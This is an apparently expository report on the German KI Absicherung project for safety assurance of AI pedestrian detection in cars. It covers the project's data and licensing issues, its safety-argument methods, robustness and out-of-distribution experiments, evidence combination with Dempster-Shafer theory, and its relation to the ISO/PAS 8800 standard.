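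The batch that used Valeo's own lidar model came too late. Valeo left it out of the last release of its detector because the camera and lidar data were not synchronised and the sensors were mounted in varying positions. The partners had planned to reserve the fifth batch for testing only, but Valeo trained its final detector on data from the third, fourth and fifth batches. It followed the project's official split, which presumably still kept some images for testing, but testing on images from the same batches as the training data is weaker than testing on a batch the detector has never seen.

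The data set was also incomplete, which better quality control would not have fixed. The ontology listed weather and lighting among the things that can vary, but someone still had to commission images of each variation. *SynPeDS* says that only some scenarios were designed to cover conditions that matter for safety or make detection harder, and it does not claim that the data set is complete or free of bias. An error rate measured on the data set therefore can't be taken as the error rate in city traffic, even for artificial pedestrians.

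Results from artificial pedestrians may not carry over to real pedestrians. Gimm and Schicktanz describe the aim as a prototype data set with which researchers could judge how well synthetic images replace real ones. This is more modest than a data set for approving cars, and I think it better describes what the partners had at the end.

### Who could use the results

The consortium agreement assigned the results different levels of confidentiality and rights of use. Nagel calls this an attempt at a new model agreement. Companies that had invested in the research wanted to limit who could use it, while the ministry and the VDA wanted outsiders to benefit too. The partners therefore bundled the 147 results into packages and decided who should receive each package.

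Partners could decide separately for each piece of code how much to reveal, as Valeo did with its lidar model. The model was background property, meaning that Valeo had brought it into the project, and Intel received it only as compiled code that it could run but not read. The code that connected the model to Intel's software was foreground property, created in the project, and Valeo shared it in readable form. The partners could thus use a realistic sensor without Valeo revealing how it worked. This is a drawback for an assurance method, because anyone checking whether the simulated sensor behaves like a real one has to test it from the outside.

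Licences also affected the research. Developers usually start with a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images, which saves time and data. Because of licensing conflicts, Valeo instead trained its combined camera and lidar detector from scratch. The project's data was still changing, and the first results were not acceptable. The automatic licence test also rejected code that used software libraries not on the project's approved list.

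The consortium shared some results outside the project. DLR gave a synthetic data set to the sister project KI Data Tooling, which used it before it had its own data. DLR also supported the publication of a common data set. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes another data set, made up of photorealistic city scenes that Intel generated as part of the project. Researchers published many of the methods in scientific papers, including a survey with 41 authors. Fraunhofer IAIS expected the results to reach standards committees, including the one working on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

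In 2026 the written record is the easiest part of the project to obtain. The German National Library of Science and Technology in Hanover provides final reports from individual partners. It added the University of Wuppertal's report, *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* by Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues (2022), to its open repository in March 2026. Intel's report, *Individueller Abschlussbericht der Intel Deutschland GmbH im Verbundprojekt KI Absicherung* (Grau, Günther and Hagn, 2023), followed in April. Anyone can download the reports for personal use, but readers may not pass them on to others. These are probably the library's standard terms, but they don't suit a project meant to produce an industry-wide method.

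It is less clear who can still get the complete data and code. The developers exchanged their networks through repositories set up for the project, and the reports do not replace those repositories. Repeating the tests would require matching versions of the images, the corrected labels, the official split and the trained networks.

### The sister projects

The other three projects in the VDA's "AI family" dealt with related problems. KI Wissen ("AI knowledge") looked for ways to build existing knowledge, such as traffic rules, into neural networks. KI Delta Learning studied how to adapt a trained network to new conditions, for instance another country or a new camera, without retraining it from scratch.

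KI Data Tooling was the project closest to KI Absicherung's data problems. It ran from April 2020 to December 2023, according to the library's record of DLR's *KI Data Tooling*. Its partners recorded real traffic at research junctions in Aschaffenburg and Braunschweig and built virtual copies of both. Researchers can then compare how a network performs on a real junction and on its copy, which is difficult with purely invented scenes. The research institute fortiss worked on efficient labelling and on detecting rare situations. In *Comprehensive data kit provides new impetus*, fortiss says it expects the shared data pipeline to benefit later development in the German car industry.

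DLR also had to connect the four projects with each other and with SET Level and VVM. Gimm and Schicktanz note that this was not part of KI Absicherung's own work plan. The post formally belonged to KI Data Tooling, so that project, which started nine months after KI Absicherung, paid for some of the coordination.

### Safe AI Engineering

The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, began in March 2025 and is due to end in February 2028. DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025) calls it "pre-competitive". It again has 24 partners, and its budget is €34.5 million, the same as that of PEGASUS. The federal economics ministry is paying €17.2 million, or half, according to DLR's *Safe AI Engineering*. DLR leads the project with the software company DXC Luxoft.

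The membership has changed to include people who will have to judge safety arguments and who can now help to develop them. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* lists the Federal Highway Research Institute, which had only been an associated partner in PEGASUS, and TÜV AI.Lab, which comes from the technical inspection sector. Mercedes-Benz and Porsche have also joined, but BMW is not listed. DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* gives a slightly different list, which omits Intel and replaces Continental with Aumovio, the company formed from Continental's automotive business.

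KI Absicherung concentrated on the period before a car goes on sale, and its test plan was meant as a starting point for the decision to release a product. Safe AI Engineering covers the whole life of an AI function, from planning and development to monitoring and improvement on the road. One planned technique is to track a network's estimates of its own uncertainty during operation. If a new kind of scooter appears in city traffic, rising uncertainty might reveal the problem before it causes an accident. This would work only if the partners could overcome the networks' overconfidence that Willers and colleagues described.

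The partners also want to standardise training and test data so that companies can use the data regardless of which system produced it. At present, images from a camera behind one car's windscreen may be a poor test for a camera in another car's bumper, and each change of sensor can mean collecting data again. KI Absicherung had a work package on changing sensors, and its trouble with lidar positions and label formats showed how quickly such differences accumulate. If the new project succeeds, it would probably save more than any single test method, because carmakers could keep using old data with new cars.

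Safe AI Engineering again uses pedestrian detection as its example. The partners will develop their method in three use cases that progress from static scenes to complex, changing traffic, using real and synthetic data. Reusing the example helps because many of the partners already have detectors, definitions and a worked safety argument from KI Absicherung, and they can see whether a new method improves on an old one. Pedestrian detection is also familiar enough that no company has to reveal a new product.

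The drawback of staying with one example, however, is that a method that works for detecting pedestrians may not transfer to a network that plans the car's route or predicts what a cyclist will do next. By 2028 the German projects will have spent almost nine years, with interruptions, on pedestrian detection. The partners have not yet shown that their method works even for that. As of December 2026, with 14 months left in the project, the goals and demonstrations that DLR and Fraunhofer IKS describe are still plans. One goal is to derive acceptance criteria, which PEGASUS and VVM left to others, from existing standards.

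## KI Absicherung: the safety argument and the tests of its evidence

The fourth subproject of KI Absicherung had to combine the other partners' detectors, images and methods into one safety argument for an emergency brake that protects pedestrians. A press release on the science news service idw describes the result as a method that "systematically identifies, makes measurable and mitigates weaknesses in AI-based functions". The partners built such a method, which leads from the car's behaviour down to individual test results. But when they tested their evidence, they found that some of it did not support the argument.

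### From the brake to the network

The safety engineers began with the whole braking system, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In this form of hazard analysis, engineers draw a system as controllers that send commands, then ask when giving or omitting a command would be dangerous. Nagel's main example of such an "unsafe control action" is the car failing to brake when a pedestrian is in the zone that is critical at its current speed. The partners first had to agree on which pedestrians were relevant, which they did at a workshop in December 2019.

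A loss scenario describes how an unsafe control action could occur. In the project's final version, each scenario listed its causes, a triggering event, the possible consequences, and a requirement on the neural network that would prevent it. The table shows how the method applies to one scenario. The unsafe control action comes from the project, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Step | Example |
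|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian at a junction |
| Unsafe control action | The car does not brake although the pedestrian is in the critical zone |
| Loss scenario | Low sun brightens the image, the network misses the pedestrian, and the car sees no reason to brake |
| Safety concern behind it | Brittleness: a small change in the image causes a large change in the output |
| Requirement on the network | Brightening the images raises the miss rate by no more than an agreed amount |
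| Mitigation | Training on artificially altered images |
| Metric | Difference in miss rate between original and brightened images |
| Evidence | Test results for the trained network |

Starting from the brake makes sense because the network can make a mistake without harming anyone. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) call a wrong output of the network an error and wrong behaviour of the whole vehicle a failure. If the camera network misses a pedestrian but the radar detects her, there is an error but no failure. Engineers can therefore improve the network or make the rest of the car more tolerant of its errors, and how good the network must be depends on how much error the rest of the car can tolerate.

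The requirements also had to be testable. Valeo found unclear and repeated passages in the drafts and proposed splitting them into "atomic aspects", each stating a single safety property as concretely as possible. The partners then matched these aspects with metrics in discussions between safety engineers and AI developers. They finished only at the end of 2021, six months before the project ended.

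### Safety concerns and countermeasures

The AI specialists worked in the opposite direction, starting from the known weaknesses of neural networks. Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns. Some, such as brittleness, directly cause wrong outputs, while others, such as incomprehensible behaviour, mainly make it hard to judge whether a network is safe. By 2023 the project's list, as Schwalbe presented it, had grown to twelve with the addition of implausible outputs, an inadequate description of the operational design domain (ODD), and inefficient algorithms.

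Inefficiency is on the list of safety problems because, as Sämann and colleagues point out, computing power in a car is limited. A network that uses most of it leaves little for a second network that could serve as a check. An implausible output might be a pedestrian of impossible size or in a physically impossible position. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) later built on the idea of such a list for autonomous systems in general.

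For each concern, the partners looked for countermeasures and for metrics to test whether these worked. One concern was unreliable confidence scores. If a well-calibrated detector reports 100 pedestrians, each with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 of them should be real. In a dissertation from the project, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, Küppers (2023) found that common detectors tend to be miscalibrated about both what an object is and where it is. He developed ways to correct the scores after training, and the corrected scores significantly improved object tracking from frame to frame.

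This is useful for a car that switches to radar when the camera network's confidence is low. But a correction learned from ordinary street scenes may not hold for images that look quite different, so the project also needed a way to recognise unfamiliar images.

The two lines of work came together late. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (2021) had said that a stringent argument needs a complete method for organising the interplay between specifications, data, training, safety measures, metrics and risk analysis. Yet Nagel reports that how the requirements from the hazard analysis related to the safety concerns was still an open question in the project's last six months. Valeo answered it by entering the concerns as causes in the loss scenarios, so that a network that meets the requirement in a scenario also deals with the concern behind it.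 The solution is neat, but for most of the three years the partners had to build parts of the argument without knowing exactly how they would fit together.

### Safety buddies

In June 2020 the project began a series of workshops that paired the developers of a method with a safety engineer, their "safety buddy", to examine what the method could contribute to the safety argument. The buddy talked to the developers, drew a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN) and presented it to the workshop for discussion. Valeo's engineers did this for Meta LRP, a method that builds on a technique for tracing a network's output back to the pixels that influenced it.

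The pairing addressed a gap between the two professions. A developer can usually show that a method improves a score, but a safety engineer wants to know which requirement the improvement supports, which assumptions about the rest of the car it depends on, and what happens when the method fails.

In the first half of 2021 the partners replaced the workshops with "evidence workstreams". Each workshop had looked at one method, whereas a workstream examined several methods that dealt with the same safety concern, such as brittleness or unreliable confidence. This suits an assurance case better, because a claim that the network is robust enough needs methods that make it robust and others that measure the result. A single method is unlikely to do both for every kind of disturbance. The partners also gave up a plan to develop three separate strategies of proof, which had proved less promising.

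Working by concern also showed that parts of the argument could be reused. The arguments for robustness against different disturbances were very similar, so Valeo wrote one template, or safety case pattern, that could be filled in for each. It wrote another for the claim that a data set is representative. That template requires a minimum number of examples of each condition in the ODD and an appropriate balance between common and rare ones. The balance is the harder requirement, because a template can't settle for its users how to weigh overall performance against rare cases, a question the team had recorded as unresolved in 2020.

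The partners connected the pieces of the safety argument with "safety contracts". Each contract contains the part of the argument that shows that one requirement is met, and the argument above it relies only on the resulting guarantee. Separate teams can then work on separate contracts, much as programmers use each other's code without reading all of it. But tests of a neural network support a guarantee only with some uncertainty, and the partners discussed at length what such a guarantee could look like.

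### The brittleness workstream

Willers and colleagues use the term "brittleness" to cover sensitivity to noise, weather and small shifts or rotations of the image. It also covers adversarial attacks, in which someone designs a pattern to fool the network. They consider printed patches especially worrying because an attacker can put one up in the street without hacking into any car.

Valeo acted as safety buddy for this workstream and held four workshops with the developers in the first half of 2022. The workshops produced two GSN arguments. One, about development, was that certain training methods make a network more robust. It covered AugMix, a technique contributed by Volkswagen that trains the network on mixtures of altered images, and adversarial training by the research institute FZI, in which developers supplement the training data with images designed to fool the network. The argument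 required evidence that each method increased overall robustness and had negligible side effects.

The other argument assessed finished networks. The team compared a baseline network with one hardened by AugMix, measuring how well each performed on clean images and on artificially disturbed ones. It filled in Valeo's template three times, with tools from three companies:

- Merantix's testing framework changed the brightness, as sunlight would.
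- Opel's assessment of distorted images added random noise.
- Neurocat's corruption framework blurred parts of the image, as movement would.

The team used the results to rate and compare the two networks and improved the template while doing so. Nagel gives no error rates for either network, so his account does not show how much AugMix helped or whether it helped equally against all three disturbances.

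The test's design is sound within its limits because each network serves as its own reference, but a small loss of performance does not make a network safe. A poor detector that finds 60 per cent of pedestrians in clean images and 58 per cent in noisy ones loses less than a good one that drops from 95 to 90 per cent. The argument therefore also needs a requirement on absolute performance. Artificially brightened images are also only a model of low sun, because real low sun can cause reflections in the camera lens as well. Users of the template must show that the model is realistic enough.

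### Does neuron coverage help?

FZI researchers also tested whether neuron coverage could serve as evidence of robustness. In conventional software testing, engineers measure how much of the program their tests have run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of artificial neurons whose activation exceeds a set threshold during the tests. If high coverage correlated with robustness, a safety case could cite it as a simple sign of thorough testing.

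Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, trained a widely used detector, YOLOv3, on about 10,000 pictures of crowds. They then altered pictures from a separate set of 5,000, using either natural changes, such as a change in contrast, or an adversarial attack. An altered picture counted as a "bug" if the detector's precision score fell to 60 per cent or less of its value for the original, or to 30 per cent or less in a stricter version. They added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector. For some of the networks, a bug also had to increase neuron coverage.

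Retraining on natural bugs raised scores on adversarial images by an average of about 61 per cent relative to the baseline, and retraining on adversarial bugs raised them by 64 per cent. But the coverage condition added no measurable benefit. Networks trained on adversarial bugs improved by 63.5 per cent with it and 67.2 per cent without it. Across original, corrupted and adversarial test images, networks trained without the condition did slightly better in five of six comparisons.

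Each group without the condition had only two networks, so these small differences do not show that coverage does harm. Some of the general improvement may also come from more training pictures. Still, Pavlitskaya and colleagues give a good reason not to accept a coverage percentage as evidence of robustness, and their result agrees with earlier studies of simpler image classifiers.

### The autoencoder test

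Early in the project, the partners built a small trial argument that relied on a variational autoencoder developed by Bosch. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. It should reconstruct images badly if they are unlike those it was trained on. A large reconstruction error could therefore warn the car, during driving, that the pedestrian detector was probably unreliable on that image.

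In 2020 Valeo tested whether the autoencoder could distinguish familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. The project's own images had too little variety in weather and light, so the team used Synthia, a public set of artificial street scenes. The team trained the autoencoder only on dawn scenes, then tested it on new dawn scenes, which should have counted as familiar, and on scenes of winter night, rain, light rain and autumn, which should not.

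The team could not tell from the reconstruction error which kind of scene an image came from. They tried two ways of calculating the error, then a measure of how unusual the compressed code was, and then three measures of distance between codes, but none of the six separated dawn from the other scenes. A few randomly chosen examples of unfamiliar scenes did have larger errors, as the theory predicts, but the pattern did not hold across the data.

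The team also used the same dawn images to train a separate network that labels every pixel of a scene. Its results for the unfamiliar example scenes were unusable, so the car needed a warning in these scenes. The team found no connection between the autoencoder's error and the network's mistakes in about 50 further images. Valeo concluded that it could not confirm that the autoencoder worked as intended.

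The experiment tested one autoencoder, trained briefly on one artificial data set, and the comparison with the network's mistakes relied on visual inspection. Other ways of detecting unfamiliar images may work better. The result is still among the most useful in the project. In a GSN diagram, a circle labelled "autoencoder detects unfamiliar input" would have filled the gap and looked as convincing as any other. It took an experiment to show that the evidence did not support this claim, and the company that ran it had not developed the method. Competing suppliers rarely get to test each other's safety methods, so this is a clear benefit of working in a consortium.

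The partners also left Valeo's argument for Meta LRP out of the final argument because it had no experimental evidence behind it. They dropped their first worked example too, which dealt with pedestrians whom a network misclassifies because of pixels outside the box drawn around them. It would have fit into the overall argument, but it was very simplified, concerned a monitoring function instead of the detector itself, and followed a strategy of proof that the team had since abandoned. The partners were right to leave out both pieces, even though including them could have made the argument look more complete.

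### Differences between training runs

Testing every method as thoroughly as the autoencoder would have taken too much work, so Valeo began to build benchmarks to compare many methods. But benchmarks usually report a single score for each method, and training a network involves chance, for example in its random starting values. Training the same design twice on the same data therefore produces two somewhat different networks. Nagel points out that an apparent improvement from a safety method may then be due to chance alone.

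The remedy is to train each network several times and compare averages, which takes a lot of computing time. Valeo tried a shortcut. At the end of training, it sharply raised the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, and then lowered it again so that the network settled into a slightly different state. Repeating this produced several networks in little more computing time than training one. But they varied less, and sometimes much less, than networks trained from scratch. Anyone relying on the shortcut would therefore underestimate the role of chance and be too confident that a safety method had worked. Further experiments with other settings did not solve the problem.

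Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained four detector designs 11 times each for *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a project-funded study with a 2022 copyright notice. They tested the resulting 44 detectors on CityPersons, a public set of real street images. The usual score for this data is a miss rate, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. It covers every pedestrian who is tall enough in the image and at least 65 per cent visible.

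The researchers added a separate score for clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground, within 22 metres of the car. This is roughly the distance a car at 30 km/h needs to stop on a slippery road: 12 metres for braking, 4 metres for processing the image, 2 metres of margin, and 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car.

| Detector design | Foreground miss rate, mean and 95% interval (%) | Usual miss rate, mean and 95% interval (%) | Usual miss rate, best run (%) |
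|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 4.5 (4.2–4.9) | 11.6 (11.2–12.1) | 10.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 5.2 (4.8–5.5) | 11.0 (10.7–11.3) | 10.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 4.7 (4.2–5.2) | 10.5 (10.1–10.8) | 9.6 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 3.8 (3.2–4.4) | 9.1 (9.0–9.2) | 8.8 |

The best run of MDLA-UP-34 beats its average by 0.9 points, more than the gap between its average and the next design's. A developer who reported only the best run could easily mistake luck for progress. The ranking also depends on the metric. FPN-ResNet-50 comes last on the usual score but second for pedestrians in the foreground, whom the braking system must detect. Only 348 of the 2,549 pedestrians the researchers categorized were in the foreground, so distant people dominate the usual score. Willers and colleagues had described this problem in theory.

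At the lowest confidence threshold, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground pedestrians, and the other seven missed one each. This result has two weaknesses as evidence for a safety case. First, a low threshold also produces "ghost detections" where no pedestrian is nearby. At the threshold chosen to minimise foreground misses, even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image, too many for a car to brake for each one. Second, finding all 348 pedestrians shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 0.9 per cent, whereas the invented pedestrian detector at the start needed a rate of one in 10,000.

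These figures are also probably somewhat optimistic, because Feifel and colleagues used the same CityPersons images to choose the best version of each detector during training and to score it afterwards. Many researchers do this when labelled images are scarce. Feifel and colleagues did so even though they were working on safety evidence and Willers and colleagues had warned against it.

### Combining expert belief

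After the tests, someone has to decide how strongly the results support the top claim. Valeo considered two mathematical approaches and developed the one based on Dempster-Shafer theory. An ordinary probability of 0.6 that a network is safe could reflect extensive but mixed evidence, or hardly any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases by dividing belief into three "masses", for safe, unsafe and undecided, which add up to one. With masses of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the support for "safe" lies between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on how much of the undecided mass would move to "safe".

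Nagel describes a scheme with three steps. First, experts judge each sub-goal, and the team converts their judgments into masses. The team then combines these into masses for the top goal. Finally, it states in plain terms whether to accept or reject the goal and how certain that conclusion is. Valeo applied the scheme to the brittleness workstream, for two networks and two types of disturbance, each at three strengths.

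Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose two test reports both bear on the claim that a network is robust against noise. Experts give the first report masses of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for safe, unsafe and undecided, and the second (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The standard formula, known as Dempster's rule, multiplies every mass from one report by every mass from the other and sorts the products:

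- **Safe**, where both reports say safe, or one does and the other is undecided: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63
- **Unsafe**, in the same way: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11
- **Undecided**, where both are undecided: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- **Conflict**, where one says safe and the other unsafe: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.17

The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.83 so that it adds up to one. Combining the two moderately encouraging reports therefore gives a fairly strong one, about (0.76, 0.13, 0.11).

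This is reasonable only if the reports are independent. If someone submits the first report twice under different names, the rule raises the mass for "safe" from 0.60 to 0.82, although the second copy adds no new information. Real tests are rarely identical, but they often share images, labels or simulation software, and an error in any of these affects every test that uses it.

The inputs are also judgments. If a more cautious expert gave the first report (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), the combined mass for "safe" would fall from 0.76 to 0.66. The calculation doesn't show which expert is right, and its two decimal places may suggest more precision than the judgments have.

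Dempster's rule can also be unsuitable for combining sub-goals. In Valeo's first, simplified example, a network had to withstand two types of disturbance, and the team tested each type on two data sets. The rule can be suitable for combining results from the two data sets, because they are evidence for the same claim. But robustness against noise and robustness against blur are different claims, and the network needs both. If the masses above belonged to two independent sub-goals of this kind, the mass for "both safe" would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the mass for "at least one unsafe" would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, leaving 0.42 undecided. The same judgments thus give 0.76 if they concern one claim and 0.30 if they concern two that must both hold. Nagel gives neither the formula that Valeo used to combine sub-goals nor any check that the items were independent, so readers cannot tell from his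 account whether the combined ratings are sound.

The scheme is still useful because it requires experts to state how much they don't know, and an assessor who disagrees with a number can change it and see whether the conclusion holds. Using it this way is better than treating the final mass as the probability that the network is safe.

### From single images to a braking car

According to Nagel, a car with a pedestrian emergency brake has to find the pedestrian in the image, estimate the distance, predict the pedestrian's path, compare it with the car's own, and brake if the two cross. The project's tests mainly covered the first task and largely ignored the other parts of perception and planning. To work out what the test results would mean for the complete braking function, Valeo had to assume fictitious algorithms in place of the missing parts.

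The gap matters because the same detector can be safe in one car and dangerous in another. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in single images, and a car brakes in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of five consecutive frames. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the pedestrian in all five frames about once in three million encounters. But if it misses a pedestrian because her dark coat blends into a dark wall, it will probably miss her in every frame. A test on single images cannot distinguish independent misses from repeated ones, so the 5 per cent miss rate is not enough to establish whether the car will brake in time.

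Other researchers saw the same weakness in safety cases for perception generally. *The Missing Link* argues that proposals for individual machine-learning components lack an argument connecting their performance to the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, and offers a template for one. KI Absicherung's loss scenarios were a serious attempt at this connection, and they explain why a given weakness of the network matters. To quantify the connection, however, the partners would have needed to test a complete braking system and measure how many of the network's errors turn into failures.

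Without such a system, they also had no firm basis for acceptance criteria. They could say that brightening an image should not raise the miss rate too much, and they could measure the increase, but they did not agree on how large an increase was acceptable. They had looked to VVM for the safety goals of the complete vehicle, but VVM left this question open too.

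## From project to standard: the case of ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a specification for the kind of component that KI Absicherung had studied. It applies to AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. The project's partners had planned to bring their results to the ISO committee, and some of them helped to write the document. It is harder to establish whether the results shaped the text, because the same ideas were available from several other sources, some involving the same people.

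### From work package to publication

KI Absicherung had a work package for dealing with standards committees and certification bodies. According to Nagel, its team was to identify the relevant committees, select and bundle results for them, organise the release of those results and, where possible, encourage the founding of new committees. A project office was to do most of this, guided by one carmaker and one supplier, while the engineers responsible for the safety argument were to explain the content. Nagel writes that the project used its results in discussions with standards bodies, but in describing the work package he names no paper that the team gave to a committee.

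ISO registered the project for ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 September 2021, when KI Absicherung had more than nine months left. The German standards body DIN gives the same date in *Road vehicles*. In June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that KI Absicherung's results would go to the committee. In December of that year, Nagel reported that Valeo and other partners were helping to write the document. According to ISO, the committee draft cleared its stage in March 2024. A full draft followed in August, and ISO published the document on 13 December.

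ISO/PAS 8800 took three years and three months, although a PAS is supposed to meet an urgent need. KI Absicherung's grant ended about a quarter of the way through, so partners that stayed in the working group until publication had to find other funding for most of that time. This is a weakness of leaving standards work to a project with a fixed end date.

The order of events also limits what the project can have contributed. The original proposal, which the British standards body BSI posted for comment as *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, already listed safety requirements, data quality, architectural measures, tools, testing and evidence for an assurance argument. The published document has a clause on each, so the committee had its outline before KI Absicherung finished matching requirements with metrics at the end of 2021, and before the brittleness workshops of 2022.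 Only the project's earlier work could have helped shape that outline, though results from its last year could have helped fill it in.

### What the document requires

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two older car standards to AI, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for built-in limits. It leaves the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to them. ISO concedes in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document concentrates instead on principles for an assurance argument that developers write for their own system. Most of its requirements specify what developers must decide, document and justify. For example, every test of an AI component must have a criterion for passing, but the developer chooses it.

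Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, a camera system that recognises stop signs. The main steps are:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers start from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They take into account how many signs it will meet, how many frames the camera takes of each and how far the car needs to stop. The resulting requirement is that the detector finds the sign, in the right place, in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres.
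2. **Design.** Developers choose a type of network, justify the choice and add protective measures. Some concern training. Others concern the architecture, such as a second channel that can compensate for the first one's errors.
3. **Data.** Developers specify the data they need and then check what they have against it. Hawkins uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a car meant for Britain, so the team removes signs that Britain doesn't use. It also adds artificial images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain.
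4. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network assemble a separate test set. It includes difficult combinations, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign.

The developer builds up the assurance argument throughout. If the detector meets its requirements only in some conditions, the developer must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who may be able to compensate for it. The document also covers the period after sale, which Hawkins leaves out. Developers monitor the system, collect data from the field and re-evaluate the argument. If they retrain the network, it goes through validation and approval again.

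ISO/PAS 8800 also offers a model for understanding why errors happen, which links a root cause, through an error of the AI system, to dangerous behaviour of the vehicle. UL Solutions, which sells training in the document, gives an example in *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. The specification for the training data omits a certain animal, so the network never learns to recognise it. The gap becomes dangerous only when such an animal is on the road. Training the network for longer would not help, because the mistake is in the data specification.

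### Who wrote it

Simon Burton led the ISO/PAS 8800 project and was convenor of the working group, according to the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024). He had been director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch before he moved to the research institute Fraunhofer IKS in September 2020, according to the institute's *Portrait of Simon Burton*. Both organisations were partners in KI Absicherung. Fraunhofer IKS worked on KI Absicherung's assurance strategy and led the planning for evaluating its safety requirements. Burton was therefore working for an institute that was helping to build KI Absicherung's safety argument when ISO registered the new document. Valeo and the other partners that Nagel mentions also connect KI Absicherung to the standard.

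However, Burton has an equally close link to a rival source. He became a visiting professor at York in 2019 and now holds its chair of systems safety. In February 2021, York researchers published AMLAS, a step-by-step method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. One of them, Hawkins, sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's subcommittee for vehicle electronics, which oversees Burton's working group. Japan's standards body runs that subcommittee's secretariat, and UL Solutions reports that experts from 17 countries developed the document. ISO names the committee in the foreword but no individual authors, so outsiders cannot count how many came from KI Absicherung.

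Some of the ideas shared by the project and the document are also older than both. Nagel's bibliography includes a 2017 paper by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann on arguing the safety of machine learning in automated driving, and a 2018 paper by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton on validation targets. Gauerhof and Heinzemann later published with other members of KI Absicherung. If a concept from these papers appears in both the project's reports and ISO/PAS 8800, the most likely explanation is that it came from the papers in both cases. The overlap in people is good evidence that the project had an opportunity to influence the document, but it doesn't show that the project did so.

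### What it cites

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 lists the publications it builds on, and no German research project is among them. Apart from the two older car standards, they are:

- ISO/IEC 22989, a general vocabulary of AI
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions across all industries
- ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems

Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) lists the same family of documents. ISO's free preview stops before the bibliography, which could still contain papers from the project.

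The AI annex of ISO 21448 is a particularly important source because one stated purpose of ISO/PAS 8800 is to harmonise it with similar guidance for automated driving. The 2021 proposal names ISO/TR 4804 as the other text to harmonise. That report grew out of a 2019 white paper by eleven companies, including Audi, BMW, Continental, Intel and Volkswagen. These five were also partners in KI Absicherung, but the white paper gave them a route into the standard that did not depend on that publicly funded project.

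Two other sources were available. The safety case was already the central requirement of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. In January 2021, a German committee unconnected with the project published VDE-AR-E 2842-61, an application guide on trustworthy AI that DKE's *The highlights of 2021* (2021) describes as the first AI standard. Engineers now use several of these documents together. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which proposes a structure for safety arguments, cites ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and a presentation from VVM.

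### Matching concepts

Nearly every part of ISO/PAS 8800 has a counterpart in KI Absicherung. But a match is good evidence of influence only if the committee could not easily have found the idea elsewhere, so the table also gives another likely source for each match.

| Part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Closest counterpart in KI Absicherung | Another likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 6: causes of AI errors | Loss scenarios with safety concerns as causes | ISO 21448 |
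| Clause 8 and Annex B: assurance argument, with a pattern for supervised learning | Overall argument and safety case patterns | AMLAS, UL 4600 |
| Clause 9: safety requirements, input space, metrics | "Atomic aspects" matched with metrics, and the ontology of scenes | AMLAS |
| Clause 10 and Annex G: architecture, robust training, calibration, unfamiliar data | The third subproject's methods | ISO/IEC TR 5469, machine-learning research |
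| Clause 11: life cycle and safety analysis of data sets | Requests for images, and the pattern for representative data | AMLAS |
| Clause 12: verification and validation | Test plan, mainly for single images | ISO 26262, ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Clause 13 and Annex E: safety analysis, with an STPA example | STPA of the emergency brake | STPA itself, which was developed at MIT |
| Clause 14: measures during operation | Little, as the project concentrated on the time before sale | ISO 21448 |
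| Clause 15: confidence in development tools | Shared container and test pipeline, built for the partners' own use | ISO 26262, ISO/IEC TR 5469 |

The STPA example is perhaps the closest match. ISO's August 2024 draft goes from a model of the control structure to unsafe control actions, causal scenarios and safety measures, much as the project did for its emergency brake. But these are the normal steps of STPA, so any group using the method would have produced a similar outline.

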